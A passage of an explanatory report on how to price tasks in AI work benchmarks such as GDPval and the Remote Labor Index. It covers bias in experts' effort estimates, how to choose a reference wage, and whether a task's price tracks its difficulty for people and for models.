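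The choice of expert also matters. Only two of the 16 studies allowed a comparison of the best and worst estimators. In both, the best expert was more accurate than the best model, and the worst expert was less accurate than the worst model. Past accuracy helps somewhat in choosing an expert. Among 20 experienced professionals, the correlation between accuracy on earlier and later tasks was 0.40. Using past errors to pick the more overoptimistic of two people would have been right 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

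### Numbers that shift an estimate

People's estimates tend to move toward a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one, which psychologists call anchoring. *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimation* (Jørgensen, 2008) describes a seminar where software professionals estimated the effort for the same system. Some read that the customer thought 50 hours was reasonable, and others read that the customer thought 1,000 hours was. Both groups also read that the customer knew little about the work and that they should ignore the customer's figure.

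Aranda ran a similar experiment for his master's thesis with 23 people, mostly graduate students, who read a manager's guess of either 2 or 20 months. The psychologist Erik Løhre tested 381 professional developers in a series of experiments, according to Science Norway's *This makes us miss the mark in completion time*. Before some of them estimated a job, he asked whether it would take less than a given number of hours.

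| Experiment | Low number first | No number | High number first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jørgensen, 50 or 1,000 hours | 99 hours | 456 hours | 555 hours |
| Aranda, 2 or 20 months | 6.8 months | 8.3 months | 17.4 months |
| Løhre, 10 hours | 30 hours | 60 hours | |
| Løhre, 1,000 hours | | 40 hours | 160 hours |

In Aranda's study, the difference between estimates made with a low number and estimates made with no number was small enough that it could be due to chance. In Jørgensen's seminar, most participants said the customer's figure had not affected them at all.

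Shepperd, Mair and Jørgensen, in *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers*, tested whether training reduces bias. They asked 410 developers how many lines of code they had written per hour on their last project, after asking some whether it was more than 1 and the rest whether it was less than 200. The two groups' answers differed by 1.19 standard deviations, a large effect. Among developers who had just attended a two- to three-hour workshop on cognitive bias, the difference was 0.72. The researchers did not assign people to the workshop at random, so differences between the companies may explain part of the reduction.

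A longer description can also raise estimates. Jørgensen reports that students estimated 117 hours for a task described on one page and 173 hours when the same text took up seven pages. Professionals' average estimate rose from 20 to 39 hours when he added irrelevant details to a description.

These effects may be smaller in ordinary work, where people have more time and more at stake. Jørgensen and Grimstad (2011), in *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimates*, paid 46 companies to estimate the same five projects and randomly gave some of them altered specifications. The companies thought it was a normal consulting job. Jørgensen's earlier slides give these median estimates:

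| Change to the specification | Original | Altered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same text on 3 pages instead of 12 | 330 hours | 295 hours | −11% |
| A preliminary budget of $10,000, or about 100 hours | 956 hours | 724 hours | −24% |
| A three-week deadline | 214 hours | 142 hours | −34% |

Jørgensen called the budget effect significant in the slides, but in the published paper he and Grimstad report that only the short deadline had a large, statistically significant effect. The budget probably lowered the estimates somewhat, as similar numbers did in the laboratory, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

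The individual companies' estimates varied much more than these medians. For the project with the three-week deadline, estimates ranged from 17 to 1,160 hours, and the middle half ranged from 134 to 347. At $60 an hour, the imputed price of this project could be about $1,000 or $70,000, depending on which company the evaluator asked.

### Getting better hours for task prices

An evaluator can keep most anchors away from experts, though not make experts immune to them. Jørgensen recommends that someone other than the estimators first remove budgets, deadlines and irrelevant text from the description. Anyone who knows the desired result should not take part in the estimate. For a benchmark built from freelance jobs, the people who estimate the hours should therefore not see the payout.

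The wording of the request also affects the estimate. In *The Effects of Request Formats on Judgment-based Effort Estimation*, Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik found that asking how much work fits into a given number of hours led to much lower estimates than asking how many hours the work needs. Estimators should also know whether the evaluator wants the most likely hours, a planned budget or a bid. Software companies often fail to distinguish these, although a bid has to be low enough to win the job.

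Each expert should estimate alone before seeing anyone else's figure. GDPval's reviewers checked hours that the task's writer had already supplied, which could have influenced them. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than three separate estimates of about eight hours would be. Discussion afterward can still reduce bias in the combined estimate, as Moløkken-Østvold found in a controlled experiment.

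Ranges show how uncertain a price is, but experts' ranges are usually too narrow. When software professionals gave a minimum and maximum that they were 90% sure of, the actual effort fell inside the range only 60% to 70% of the time, according to Jørgensen's 2007 review. He advises basing the range on past errors instead, according to the summary in AcaWiki's *What we do and don't know about software development effort estimation*.

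An evaluator can measure those errors by timing professionals on a random sample of the tasks. Suppose the median task in the sample takes 1.3 times its estimated hours, and 80% of the tasks take between 0.8 and 2.5 times their estimates. A new task estimated at eight hours would then have a central value of 10.4 hours and a range of 6.4 to 20. At $50 an hour, its price would be $520, with a range of $320 to $1,000.

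Timing a sample also reveals errors that all the experts share. If 100 tasks of equal size each have an independent error of about 50%, most of the errors cancel and the total is off by about 5%. But if the experts consistently estimate 30% too low, the total will be 30% too low however many tasks there are. When a few tasks make up much of the total, as in GDPval, errors cancel less well, so it makes sense to time those tasks or get more estimates for them.

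### Where the comparison with software projects fails

The constants in COCOMO come from whole projects. The University of Pittsburgh's *COCOMO*, a course page, recommends the model for large projects and suggests tables of labor cost per task for small ones. COCOMO's estimate can be far off for a small job such as the repair of the café's booking form, which took the freelancer three hours. If she fixed the fault by changing five lines, basic COCOMO would give 1.4 hours, while a clumsier repair of 50 lines would give almost 16. Most of her time might have gone into finding the fault, which the number of lines doesn't measure.

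Most of GDPval's occupations don't produce code, so counting lines or function points is useless for pricing work such as a concierge's manual. Analogy and group estimation still work if there are comparable jobs and people who know them.

Software estimates and GDPval's reported hours may also contain different errors. Software estimators predict unfinished work, and the requirements can change. A GDPval task has a fixed brief, and its writer reports the hours after producing the deliverable, partly from memory. This removes some causes of overruns, but the writer may misremember how long the work took. An evaluator therefore can't use studies of software projects to decide how much to add to or subtract from GDPval's hours.

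Studies of small changes to existing software are a closer match. In his review of expert estimation, Jørgensen describes one study of 140 such changes and another of 145 maintenance tasks. In both studies, experts were more accurate than the models based on function points. In the first, a model that estimated by analogy was even more accurate, but it could use data from every other task in the set, while the experts had data only from earlier tasks. An evaluator who has timed a sample of tasks can give experts the same advantage by showing them the whole sample before they estimate the rest.

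## Choosing the reference wage

A task's price depends on the hourly rate as well as the estimated hours. Several rates exist for the same work, and each is suited to a different question. A ten-hour software development task is a good example because SWE-Lancer and GDPval both include software work and the US government publishes detailed wages for developers.

### One ten-hour task at nine rates

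| Rate | Question it answers | Per hour | Ten hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index average | What did freelancers report for this benchmark's projects? | $22 | $219 |
| 10th percentile wage | What does a low-paid American developer earn? | $40 | $396 |
| Median wage, May 2024 | What did a typical developer earn in the year GDPval used? | $64 | $640 |
| Median wage, May 2025 | What does a typical developer earn in newer data? | $65 | $654 |
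| Mean wage, May 2025 | What is the total wage bill divided by the hours? | $71 | $712 |
| Median wage plus benefits | What does a typical developer's pay package cost the employer? | $94 | $944 |
| 90th percentile wage | What does a highly paid, perhaps senior, developer earn? | $103 | $1,032 |
| Median wage plus benefits and overhead | What does an hour of the developer's work cost in full? | $124 | $1,244 |
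| Consultancy's billing rate | What would an outside firm charge a client? | $196 | $1,956 |

The hourly wages for May 2025 come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) report *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). The percentiles are annual salaries from the BLS's *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, divided by a standard working year of 2,080 hours. The May 2024 figure is a BLS annual median, converted the same way. The last two rates in the table that include overhead rest on assumptions explained below. The Remote Labor Index average covers mostly design, video and similar work, so a freelance developer may well charge more.

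The highest price is about nine times the lowest. Even among American employees, the 90th percentile wage is 2.6 times the 10th. This spread is about as wide as the middle half of the 46 companies' estimates for the project with the three-week deadline, so a poor choice of wage can distort the price as much as a poor estimate of the hours.

### What the published wage includes

The government's wage figures come from a survey of employers. They cover regular pay before tax, including commissions, production bonuses and tips. They exclude overtime, other bonuses and employer spending on benefits.

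The survey also leaves out self-employed people and partners in unincorporated firms, which matters more for some professions than others. One of the legal experts quoted by Patwardhan and colleagues had been a partner at several of the largest American law firms. If those firms were unincorporated, the survey would not have counted the expert's pay as a partner.

The median wage is what the worker in the middle earns. The mean is the right figure for a total, because multiplying it by all the hours worked gives the whole wage bill. Patwardhan and colleagues used mean pay to find the occupations with the largest total wages, but they priced the tasks with medians. The mean is 9% above the median for software developers, 28% above for general and operations managers ($64.87 against $50.85), and 49% above for personal financial advisors ($75.32 against $50.51). Switching from medians to means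 would raise the price of a manager's tasks relative to a developer's.

The evaluator also has to decide which occupation a task belongs to. The café's booking form took three hours to repair. At the median hourly wage of a web developer ($44.54), the repair has an imputed price of $134. At the median wage of a computer programmer ($48.26) it is $145, and at that of a software developer ($65.38) it is $196. Any of the three could have fixed the form, and the owner's payment of $150 falls within that range of prices.

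### From the wage to the employer's cost

An employer pays for more than wages. In March 2026, private employers spent an average of $72.99 per hour worked on professional and related occupations, of which $50.53 was wages and salaries, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026). The rest went on paid leave, overtime and bonuses, insurance, retirement plans and legally required contributions such as Social Security. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a multiplier:

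$72.99 / $50.53 = 1.44

Multiplying the developer's median wage of $65.38 by this factor gives $94.44 an hour. Both surveys exclude overtime and nonproduction bonuses from the wage, so the multiplication doesn't count them twice. The result is still approximate, because the professional group is broad and benefits may make up a larger or smaller share of developers' pay than average.

The multiplier also varies by occupation and employer. In the same data, it is 1.33 for private sales workers, 1.46 for private office and administrative workers, and 1.75 for office and administrative workers in state and local government. An evaluator who applies one average multiplier to every task will underestimate the cost of government office work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation Summary* (2026) gives June 2026 figures for private industry as a whole of 1.46 for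 full-time workers and 1.25 for part-time workers.

None of these figures include overhead, such as office space, computers, software licenses and supervision. Overhead differs so much between employers that any single number is a guess. The table adds an assumed $30 an hour for overhead, which brings the cost of the developer's time to $124.44.

A consultancy has to recover all of this from the hours it can bill. Its developers also spend time on training, sales and waiting for the next project, and no client pays for that directly. If 70% of their working hours are billable and the firm adds 10% for profit, the rate is:

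($94.44 + $30) / 0.70 × 1.10 = $195.55 an hour

With only 60% of hours billable, it would be $228. These are assumptions, not market data, so an evaluator who wants to price work at consultancy rates should collect real quotes. The example still shows that a billing rate of three times the developer's wage doesn't have to mean a large profit.

An independent freelancer's rate also has to cover her benefits and unbilled hours. To match the employee's wage and benefits with 70% of her hours billable, an American developer would have to charge about $135 an hour, not counting the cost of her computer. Many freelancers charge far less, partly because of where they live and how much competition they face. A freelance rate can therefore be well above or well below an employee's wage, so an evaluator can't derive one from the other.

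### GDPval's experts and the median wage

Patwardhan and colleagues warn in a footnote to their cost analysis that median wages probably understate the market cost of their experts, whom they recruited for being highly experienced.

They don't estimate the size of the understatement, but the spread of wages within an occupation gives some idea of it. In Bureau of Labor Statistics data for May 2022, a software developer at the 75th percentile earned 27% more than the median. In May 2025, one at the 90th percentile earned 58% more than the median. If wages in GDPval's other occupations had the same spread, the average public task, priced at $361, would cost $458 at the 75th percentile and $570 at the 90th. Adding benefits at the professional rate would raise the $458 to about $660.

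A percentile is only a rough substitute for seniority. Pay also depends on location, employer and performance, and a developer earning the median wage may already have years of experience. The wage data don't show which percentile matches the experts' average of 14 years of experience.

Multiplying an experienced worker's hours by the median wage also makes the price too low if experienced people work faster. Suppose a senior developer earns $83 an hour and finishes the example task in ten hours, while a developer on the median wage needs 13. The task costs $830 if the senior developer does it and $850 if the other one does. Ten hours at the median wage comes to $654, which is less than either of those costs. GDPval's prices are too low in this way to the extent that its experts reported their own times. If they reported how long a typical colleague would need, the hours and the wage both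 describe a typical worker.

On the other hand, a task written by a veteran may not need a veteran to do it. OpenAI wanted experienced people so that the tasks would be realistic, and its reviewers checked only that another member of the occupation could complete each one. An employer might give some of this work to someone in their second year. For those tasks, the median wage could be higher than what the employer has to pay.

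The footnote's warning is therefore right about the cost of hiring those particular experts. It is less clear whether GDPval understates the cost of getting the tasks done. Leaving out benefits and overhead lowers the price, but seniority could raise or lower it.

### Location, purchasing power and year

A national median doesn't show how widely wages vary within the country. Registered nurses earned an average of $101,420 in May 2025, but state averages ranged from about $77,000 in Alabama and South Dakota to $150,280 in California. Ten hours of a nurse's time would cost about $370 in Alabama and $723 in California. Wages also vary by type of employer. Software publishers paid their median developer $164,550 a year, 25% more than firms in computer systems design did.

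Differences between countries can be larger, as in the earlier comparison of remote workers' pay in India and the United States. An evaluator who uses foreign wages must also convert them to dollars, either at the market exchange rate or by purchasing power. Suppose a developer abroad earns the equivalent of $20 an hour at the market exchange rate, and goods that cost $100 in the United States cost $40 where she lives. Her hourly pay buys what $50 would buy in the United States. The ten-hour task would be priced at $200 using the exchange rate and $500 using purchasing power.

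An American client who hires her pays $200, so a claim about that client's costs should use the exchange rate. No buyer pays the adjusted figure, which describes her standard of living, but it could be useful for comparing what workers in different countries get for the same task.

The choice of year usually matters less. The median developer's hourly wage rose from $61.18 in May 2022 to $65.38 in May 2025, which adds $42 to the price of the example task. A wage index can bring an older figure up to date. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Compensation costs for private industry workers up 3.3 percent* (2026) reports wage growth of 3.1% over the year to June 2026, which would raise the May 2025 median to about $67.

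Benefits can grow at a different rate from wages, so an evaluator who includes them in a price needs an index of total compensation to update it. FRED's *Employment Cost Index*, a data series on the website of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, shows a 3.8% rise for private professional workers between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026. Small yearly changes add up when an evaluator compares a new benchmark with one whose prices are five or ten years old.

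### Implied hourly rates

Dividing a benchmark's average price by its average time gives an implied hourly rate:

| Figures | Average price | Average time | Implied rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, public tasks, cost analysis | $361 | 404 minutes | $54 |
| GDPval, public tasks, summary statistics | $398.46 | 9.49 hours | $42 |
| GDPval, all tasks | $391.44 | 8.63 hours | $45 |
| GDPval, experts' time to review a deliverable | $86 | 109 minutes | $47 |
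| Remote Labor Index, projects | $632.60 | 28.9 hours | $22 |

The rates in the first and last rows are ratios of averages, not averages of what people earned per hour, so they don't show that GDPval's professionals earn two and a half times as much as the Remote Labor Index's freelancers. For example, if one project paid $100 for two hours and another paid $400 for 40 hours, the first freelancer earned $50 an hour and the second $10, an average of $30. Dividing the average price by the average time gives about $12, because the long project makes up most of the total hours.

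In GDPval, the same division gives an average of the occupational wages in which every hour counts equally, so long tasks have more influence. This is why reviewing and doing the tasks can imply different rates, even though Patwardhan and colleagues priced both with median wages. A task that takes a week might take an hour to review. (The difference between $54 and $42 is another matter, since both describe the time and price of doing the same 220 tasks.)

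Missing data affect the Remote Labor Index's implied hourly rate, because Mazeika and colleagues have a price but no hours for about 26 projects. If the $22,500 project is one of these, it raises the average price but not the average hours, and leaving it out would lower the rate from $22 to about $18.50. Calculating the rate only from projects with both figures would remove this problem.

GDPval's rate reflects American employees' wages in a single year, while the other benchmark's rate comes from prices that freelancers reported for projects from different years. Inflation alone can't explain the difference, because five years of it at 3% a year would raise $22 only to about $25.50. The rest could come from the kind of work, the workers' countries, competition on the platforms or errors in the reported hours, but the averages alone aren't enough to separate these causes.

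The rates are still useful for converting dollars into hours of work. At $54 an hour, $100,000 of completed tasks represents about 1,870 hours, compared with about 4,570 hours at $22 an hour.

### One wage for everyone or one for each occupation

An evaluator could avoid choosing among occupations by applying one wage to every task. The median hourly wage for all American employees was $24.51 in May 2025. At that rate, GDPval's 1,320 tasks would be worth about $279,000 instead of $517,000.

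With a uniform wage, pricing adds nothing to timing. If *w* is the wage, *h* the hours for a task, and *s* is 1 when the model completes the task and 0 when it doesn't, the model's share of the total price is:

Σ(*w* · *h* · *s*) / Σ(*w* · *h*) = Σ(*h* · *s*) / Σ*h*

A uniform wage cancels out of the share, so the share would be the same at $10 or $1,000 an hour. This is an argument for reporting only hours. It is also the main advantage of a uniform wage, because the result can't depend on how much different kinds of work pay.

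Using a separate wage for each occupation can change which model ranks higher. Suppose one model completes 10 hours of software development and another completes 20 hours of tax preparation. The second has done twice as much work by time. But at the median hourly wages of $65.38 for software developers and $26.40 for tax preparers, the first has completed $654 of work and the second $528.

Part of that wage difference may reflect skill. Developers may have spent longer learning their trade, and if employers compete for them, the higher wage reflects what other employers would pay for an hour of their time. Using a uniform wage values an hour of routine data entry the same as an hour of work that few people can do.

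But wages also reflect things that have little to do with the work. Licensing rules limit who may offer a service, which can raise license holders' pay even if others could do some of the tasks equally well. Workers with a strong union or many potential employers can earn more for the same hour of work than workers with neither. If employers discriminate against the women who make up most of an occupation, its wages will be lower than they would otherwise be for the same skills, and a benchmark that uses those wages will give its work less weight.

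Accountants and auditors have a median wage of $40.23 an hour, so ten hours spent on tax returns would be worth $402 at their rate and $264 at a tax preparer's. Accountants may earn more because they do the returns better, handle harder cases or have a professional qualification that limits competition. An evaluator who labels the task "accounting" includes all of these in the price, and the wage table doesn't show how much each contributes.

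Whether this is a flaw depends on the claim. An employer's payroll includes the effects of licensing and discrimination, so a measure of what employers spend should include them too, but a measure of how much useful work a model can do should not. When a benchmark's results will serve both purposes, the evaluator can calculate them once with occupational wages and again with a uniform wage. If two models change places, the evaluator should tell readers that the ranking depends on the wages.

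### Matching the wage to the claim

A claim about the price of work always involves a worker and a payer, whether or not it names them. The reference wage should be the rate between those two people in their country and year. For a claim about employees' earnings, the evaluator should use wages without benefits, taking the median for a typical worker or the mean for a total. For a claim about an employer's costs, the evaluator should add benefits and any overhead the work requires. Whether the employer could save that money by using a model is a separate question. A claim about outsourcing needs quotes or payouts for the same kind of service, and a claim about particular experts needs their own rates. If a claim doesn't involve payment, the evaluator can report hours alone.

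By this rule, GDPval's total shows only that American employees earning the median May 2024 wage for their occupation would have made about $517,000 for the estimated hours. Calculating what the experts themselves would charge, or what a company would pay a consultancy for the same deliverables, would require different rates. If an evaluator publishes the hours, occupation and wage for every task, other people can make those calculations without pricing the tasks again.

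## Testing whether price tracks difficulty

A $1,000 bug fix sounds harder than a $100 one. If higher-priced tasks are generally harder, a model that starts to complete the expensive tasks in a benchmark can do harder work than before. But if price mostly reflects the length of the job or the client's hurry, the model may only be completing longer or more urgent tasks.

The claim that price tracks difficulty can mean three things, and each needs its own test:

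- Hours: tasks that take people longer have higher prices.
- Human failure: people fail more often at tasks with higher prices.
- Model failure: models fail more often at tasks with higher prices.

Only the failure tests are about difficulty as such. Prices can rise neatly with hours in a benchmark whose longest tasks are routine.

### How to run the tests

For the hours test, an evaluator fits a line to the logarithms of price and hours:

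log *P* = *a*ₖ + *b* · log *h* + *e*

*P* is the task's price, *h* is the human hours and *e* is the part of the price that the line doesn't explain. Each job category *k* has its own constant *a*ₖ, so the test compares logos with logos and floor plans with floor plans. If *b* is 1, doubling the hours doubles the price. If *b* is 0.8, doubling the hours raises the price by only 74%, so longer jobs pay less per hour.

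An attempt either succeeds or fails, so the failure tests need a logistic regression:

log(*q* / (1 − *q*)) = *a*ₖ + *c* · log *P* + *d* · log *h*

Here *q* is the probability of success, and the constants are new. The important constant is *c*, which measures the effect of price among tasks of the same category and length. If *c* is −0.5, doubling the price multiplies the odds of success by about 0.71, lowering a 50% chance to 41%. If *c* is close to zero, price adds no information about difficulty beyond the hours. The evaluator should also fit the equation without the hours, since an expensive task may be harder simply because it is longer.

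This procedure doesn't work for GDPval within an occupation. Each task's price is its hours multiplied by the same wage, so *b* is 1 by construction, and no regression can separate the effect of price from the effect of hours. It would be better to replace price with the experts' difficulty ratings, which average 3.20 out of 5 with a standard deviation of 0.92 across the full set. That would show whether models lose more often on tasks experts consider hard.

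Small samples are another obstacle. The Remote Labor Index has 240 projects in 23 categories, and Claude Fable 5 completed 38 of the projects, an average of fewer than two per category. An evaluator would have to merge the categories into a few broad groups, such as audio, 3D design and code, before testing whether price tracks difficulty.

### Price and hours

Mazeika and colleagues report a correlation of 0.785 between the logarithm of cost and the logarithm of time for the about 202 Remote Labor Index projects with both figures. Squaring this gives 0.616, so differences in hours account for about 62% of the variance in log cost.

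Projects that take the same time can still differ widely in price. Both cost and time roughly follow a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms form a bell curve. Given that shape, the published means and medians imply that an 11.5-hour project typically costs about $200, with two thirds of such projects costing between $80 and $510. They also imply that doubling the hours raises the price by about 84%. These estimates are based on summary figures, and a few very large projects affect them a lot.

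The correlation could be too high because the same professional reported both numbers and may have calculated the hours from the price. When the price is the professional's own estimate of a fair one, they probably based it on the hours. In both cases, the correlation would come from the professional's calculation and would not show that clients pay in proportion to time. Rounding and poor memory, however, add random errors that weaken a correlation. To find out which effect is larger, the team could repeat the calculation with verified payouts and hours from a platform's time-tracking software.

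The figure also pools all the categories. If 3D projects are long and expensive while data entry jobs are short and cheap, part of the correlation comes from differences between categories, and price could follow hours less closely within each one.

Software contests allow a comparison that doesn't rely on anyone's memory of the hours worked. On the platform TopCoder, clients announce a prize and programmers compete for it. Lotfalian Saremi, Saremi and Martinez-Mejorado (2020), in *How Much Should I Pay?*, regressed the prizes for 514 completed tasks on the tasks' recorded features. The full model explained 54% of the variance in prizes, and a model with only the statistically significant features explained 51%. These figures may overstate how closely the prize tracks the work, because some of the recorded features, such as the number of registrants, can depend on the prize.

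Many TopCoder prizes seem to be defaults. Of the 99 tasks that Lotfalian Saremi and colleagues used to test one prediction method, 59 had a prize of exactly $750. The method predicted the right prize 64% of the time, but always guessing $750 would have been right 60% of the time. Across the dataset, the programs ranged from 310 to 21,925 lines of code. When most jobs have the same price, you can't use price to tell which are harder, even if the clients know.

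### Price and human failure

SWE-Lancer, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index can't show whether people fail more often at expensive tasks, because they include only work that somebody finished. Contest and bounty platforms also keep records of jobs that nobody completed.

*Impact of Task Cycle Pattern on Project Success in Software Crowdsourcing* (2021) describes a dataset of 4,907 TopCoder tasks from 2014 and 2015 that includes each task's prize and outcome. *Study on Patterns and Effect of Task Diversity in Software Crowdsourcing* (Martinez Mejorado, Saremi and Yang, 2020) reports an average failure rate of 15.7%. At that rate, the dataset would contain about 770 failures, enough for a logistic regression with many categories.

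"Failure" covers two outcomes here. *CrowdSim* (2021), a simulation study of such contests, counts a task as starved or cancelled if it receives no submissions or none that qualify. A task is probably hard if five programmers submit code and none of it works, but if nobody submits anything, the prize may be too low, or everyone may be busy with other contests. The TopCoder dataset records both submissions and valid submissions, so an evaluator can separate these cases.

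Price is also linked to human failure in two opposite ways. Clients may offer more for harder jobs, which people fail at more often, but a larger prize attracts more and better people, which makes failure less likely. These can cancel out, so finding no relationship between price and failure rate wouldn't prove that price is unrelated to difficulty. Martinez Mejorado and colleagues found the lowest failure rate in the group of tasks where workers responded to both the prize and the complexity, which fits the idea that a prize has to be judged relative to the job.

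Bounties on open-source software show the same problem. Anyone who wants a bug fixed or a feature added can promise money for it on Bountysource. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Bounties in Open Source Development on GitHub*, studied 3,509 requests with bounties worth $406,425 in total. They counted a request as successful if a developer closed it and collected the money, and as failed if it was still open. The correlation between bounty size and success was weak but positive (0.14), so requests with larger bounties were slightly more likely to succeed.

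The relationship between bounty size and success depends on the project. Among projects with only one bounty request, the successful bounties were typically about 2.5 times as large as the failed ones. Among the nine projects with more than 50 requests, there was usually no significant difference. In some projects, developers complete almost every request. They had collected the bounty on 43 requests from ESLint, a tool for checking code, and only one was still open. In a dataset with many cheap ESLint requests, low prices would look like a sign of easy work, when an active community could be the real reason so many requests were completed.

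To keep the busiest projects from dominating, Zhou and colleagues drew 500 projects at random from each of three groups, took one request from each project and repeated this 100 times. They fitted logistic regressions, starting from 27 possible influences on success and removing those that overlapped. How early someone offered the first bounty and how often the project used bounties mattered most overall. The bounty amount mattered most only in projects with a single bounty request. An evaluator with marketplace records could use the same method with clients in place of projects.

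### Model success on longer tasks

Model failure is easier to interpret than human failure because each model in a benchmark attempts every task regardless of price. With human workers, higher pay can attract more skilled people. Two evaluations have published results broken down by human working time, and those results conflict.

GDPval found that models did best on tasks of up to two hours and that their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. It prices each task by multiplying the hours it takes by the occupation's median hourly wage, so if win rates fall with hours within an occupation, they also fall with price.

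The Center for AI Safety found no such decline on the Remote Labor Index, where success rates were flat or rose slightly with the time the professional had needed. It concluded that human time is a poor guide to what models can do across such varied work. For example, a skilled person can transcribe a piece of music or playtest a game fairly quickly, but models can't yet do either, while they finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. The Center therefore decided against reporting a time horizon.

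The two benchmarks cover different ranges of task length, which might explain part of the disagreement. A quarter of GDPval's public tasks take 2.4 hours or less. If times on the Remote Labor Index follow the log-normal shape, only about a tenth of its projects take two hours or less, or about 20 of those with a recorded time. The Remote Labor Index therefore has little data in the range where models did best on GDPval.

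Low scores also make a decline harder to see. Suppose longer tasks halve the odds of success. A model that succeeds on 48% of short tasks, close to Claude Opus 4.1's overall score on GDPval, would succeed on 32% of the longer ones. A model that succeeds on 8.3%, as Claude Opus 4.8 did on the Remote Labor Index, would drop only to 4.3%.

Chance could hide a drop of that size. If an evaluator split the 202 timed projects into four equal groups by length, Fable 5 would have about eight successes in each group at its overall rate of 15.8%. With so few successes, the true rate in a group could be from about 6% to 26%. Results from a model with more successes would give a more precise answer.

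Grading may push the two results in opposite directions. The Remote Labor Index's 20-minute grading limit makes mistakes in long projects easier to miss, which would raise the success rate for longer work. GDPval's graders took longer and chose between the model's deliverable and the human expert's. An expert who spends a week on a task may produce work that is harder to beat, which would lower the model's success rate for longer work.

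These differences could reduce the gap between the two findings, but they don't explain why success would rise with hours. The mix of jobs could explain that rise.

### How pooling job types can mislead

Suppose a model attempts 200 projects, half coding and half animation. The table shows two invented sets of results:

| | Short projects completed | Long projects completed |
|---|---|---|
| **Set A** | | |
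| Coding | 16 of 20 (80%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| Animation | 24 of 80 (30%) | 0 of 20 (0%) |
| All projects | 40 of 100 (40%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| **Set B** | | |
| Coding | 48 of 80 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Animation | 2 of 20 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All projects | 50 of 100 (50%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |

In set A, longer projects are harder in both categories, but the total shows no trend because most of the long projects are coding, which the model is good at. In set B, length makes no difference in either category, but the total falls from 50% to 20% because most of the long projects are animation. Replacing "short" and "long" with "cheap" and "expensive" gives the same percentages, so a pooled comparison of price and success can also hide a trend that exists within the categories or show one that doesn't.

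The Remote Labor Index could resemble set A if its long projects included a lot of work that models do well, such as coding. Mazeika and colleagues also left out content writing, partly because AIs could already complete many of those projects. If the writing jobs were mostly short, leaving them out removed many short successes and flattened the trend.

GDPval could resemble set B. Some of its occupations have low win rates for every model, and if long tasks are concentrated in those occupations, win rates would fall with length even if length itself didn't matter. GDPval's public set has only five tasks per occupation, which is too few to estimate a separate trend for each. A regression with a constant for each occupation could still combine the within-occupation comparisons across all 44.

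The published trends describe each benchmark's whole set of tasks, so they don't show whether making a given kind of job longer makes it harder for a model.

### Comparing model success with payouts

SWE-Lancer is better suited to testing price, because clients paid for its coding tasks. The dataset in Inspect Evals lists a price for each task, so anyone who runs a model on it can regress success on log price. The evaluator should analyze coding and managerial tasks separately, because a managerial task has the price of a fix that the model doesn't write. The dataset doesn't record how many hours each task took, so if models failed more often on expensive coding tasks, the regression alone couldn't show whether those tasks were harder than others of the same length or just longer.

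A rougher check needs only two overall figures, the share of issues a model gets right and the share of the available money it earns. *SWE-Manager* (2026), which tests a method for choosing between proposed fixes, reports both. If the share of money is smaller, the issues the model got right paid less than average.

Skewed prices make this check unreliable. On the Remote Labor Index in October 2025, Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only $1,720 of the $143,991 available, or 1.2%. Its six successes averaged $287, compared with $633 for the whole set. The median project costs only $200, so Manus's successes weren't especially cheap by that measure. The gap between $287 and $633 is weak evidence that expensive projects are harder, because six projects drawn at random would also usually average less than $633.

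Comparing the average log price of completed and failed projects would reduce the influence of the most expensive ones. An evaluator could also shuffle the prices among the projects many times and count how often the gap between the two averages is at least as large as the real one. This test works even for a model with few successes, and shuffling only within each category avoids the pooling problem.

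### When a price rises because nobody solves the job

The case for treating price as a sign of difficulty is stronger when a client has raised the price after earlier offers failed, as with the bug that no one solved for $250 and that finally cost $1,000. The opening price is one client's guess. In Frontside's *Paying Open Source Contributors with Puneet Lath*, a podcast interview, Expensify's director of research and development says the company might offer $500 or $1,000 for a fix "depending on the bug". If freelancers turn a bug down because it is too hard for the money, the client learns that the guess was too low. By the time someone accepts $1,000, the price may reflect the judgment of dozens of programmers, which an expert's estimate of the hours would not include.

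This argument holds only if people looked at the job and turned it down because it was hard. They may never have seen it, or the original offer may have been too low even for routine work. On Bountysource, 795 of the 3,509 requests had more than one bounty. But a second bounty can come from another user who wants the same feature, in which case the total measures demand.

Prices can also rise for every job at once. Open Collective, which runs a funding platform for community projects, announced in *Scaling up our Bounty Program* that it was doubling its bounties to get more work done and attract a wider range of contributors. A fix of "medium complexity" that had paid $250 would now pay $500, though it was no harder than before. The complexity labels don't measure difficulty separately from time, because they correspond to estimated hours of work: under an hour for minimal, one to two hours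 for simple and about a day for medium.

Old requests do seem harder to complete. Zhou and colleagues found that when the first bounty came more than 180 days after the request, only about 30% succeeded, and the requests that developers did close took longer. They suggest difficulty as one possible reason. Another is that old requests go out of date. Someone offered $5 for a feature in an Ubuntu Phone app almost a year after it was requested, and the developers closed the request because people no longer used the phone. Even if difficulty explains most of the pattern, that would link difficulty to how long a request stayed open, not to the size of the bounty.

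An evaluator with a full price history can test the argument by splitting the final price in two:

log(final price) = log(opening price) + log(final price / opening price)

The final price combines the client's first guess with any later increases, so the logistic regression includes the two separately. Suppose two bugs each end up at $1,000. One started at that price, and the other started at $250 and rose after the client rejected six proposed fixes. If models fail more often on bugs like the second one, among jobs of similar length and type, the increase is evidence of difficulty that the final price alone doesn't show.

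When the price of an issue rises, the rejected attempts matter as much as the increase. Expensify has freelancers explain their approach before they write any code, so the discussion of an issue may show how many people tried and what was wrong with their ideas. Some rejected proposals may also have worked, but the client preferred another. If the price rises with no proposals, the client probably had trouble attracting anyone, and benchmark designers should not treat the extra money as a sign that the bug was hard.

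## Checking which jobs were outsourced and kept

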